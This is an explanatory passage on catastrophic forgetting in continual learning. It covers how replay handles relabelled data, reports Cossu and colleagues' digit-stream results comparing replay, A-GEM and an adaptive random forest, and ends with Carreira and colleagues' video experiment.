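
Replay makes the second case harder, because the buffer still contains photographs with the old name. Suppose the program gives equal weight to a new photograph and a stored one that look almost the same, and $p$ is the probability of the new name. If only the two names are possible, the loss is

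$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log p - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p = 0.5$, so the network learns to guess between the two names. More training doesn't help until the program removes or relabels the old photograph.

Cossu and colleagues tested both kinds of change on handwritten digits. In the first stream, the network had to tell odd digits from even ones, and each stage introduced two new digits. In the second, all ten digits appeared throughout, but the question changed, for example from whether a digit was even to whether it was greater than four or a multiple of three. The networks trained in one pass with batches of ten, and the replay buffer held 500 images.

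The researchers measured performance with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers no better than chance. The table gives the average over the current and earlier stages:

| Method | New digits, same question | Same digits, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| A-GEM | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| No protection against forgetting | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.40 | 0.24 |

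The adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that detects changes in the stream and adjusts to them, forgot old digits badly when the question stayed the same. When the questions changed, it learned the current one better than any of the neural networks, while replay had the most difficulty.

The low averages in the last column are partly due to the test, which scores the network on old questions without telling it which question to answer. A 9 requires "yes" if the question is whether the digit is greater than four and "no" if the question is whether it is prime, so no network that gives a single answer per image could do well on all the questions. Replay's slow learning of the current question is therefore better evidence of harm than these averages. The program also computed each image's 30 input numbers beforehand from the whole dataset, so the experiment did not test how well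 the networks learn features from a stream.

Most real changes would contradict only some of what a network has learned. When one friend changes her name, the program should replace the labels on her photographs and keep replaying everyone else's. A sudden rise in errors can signal a change, but new classes also cause errors, so the program would have to check whether the errors occur on images it used to classify correctly. Deleting old knowledge is risky if the old conditions might return, and Cossu and colleagues suggest keeping it available even when the network isn't using it.

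Forgetting can also be acceptable when the old answers are still right but the network no longer needs them. In Carreira and colleagues' video experiment, frequent updates improved the larger model's score on the current stream but lowered its score on other videos. That could be worthwhile for a camera that stays in one building, but a robot that moves between buildings would lose accuracy each time it entered another one.
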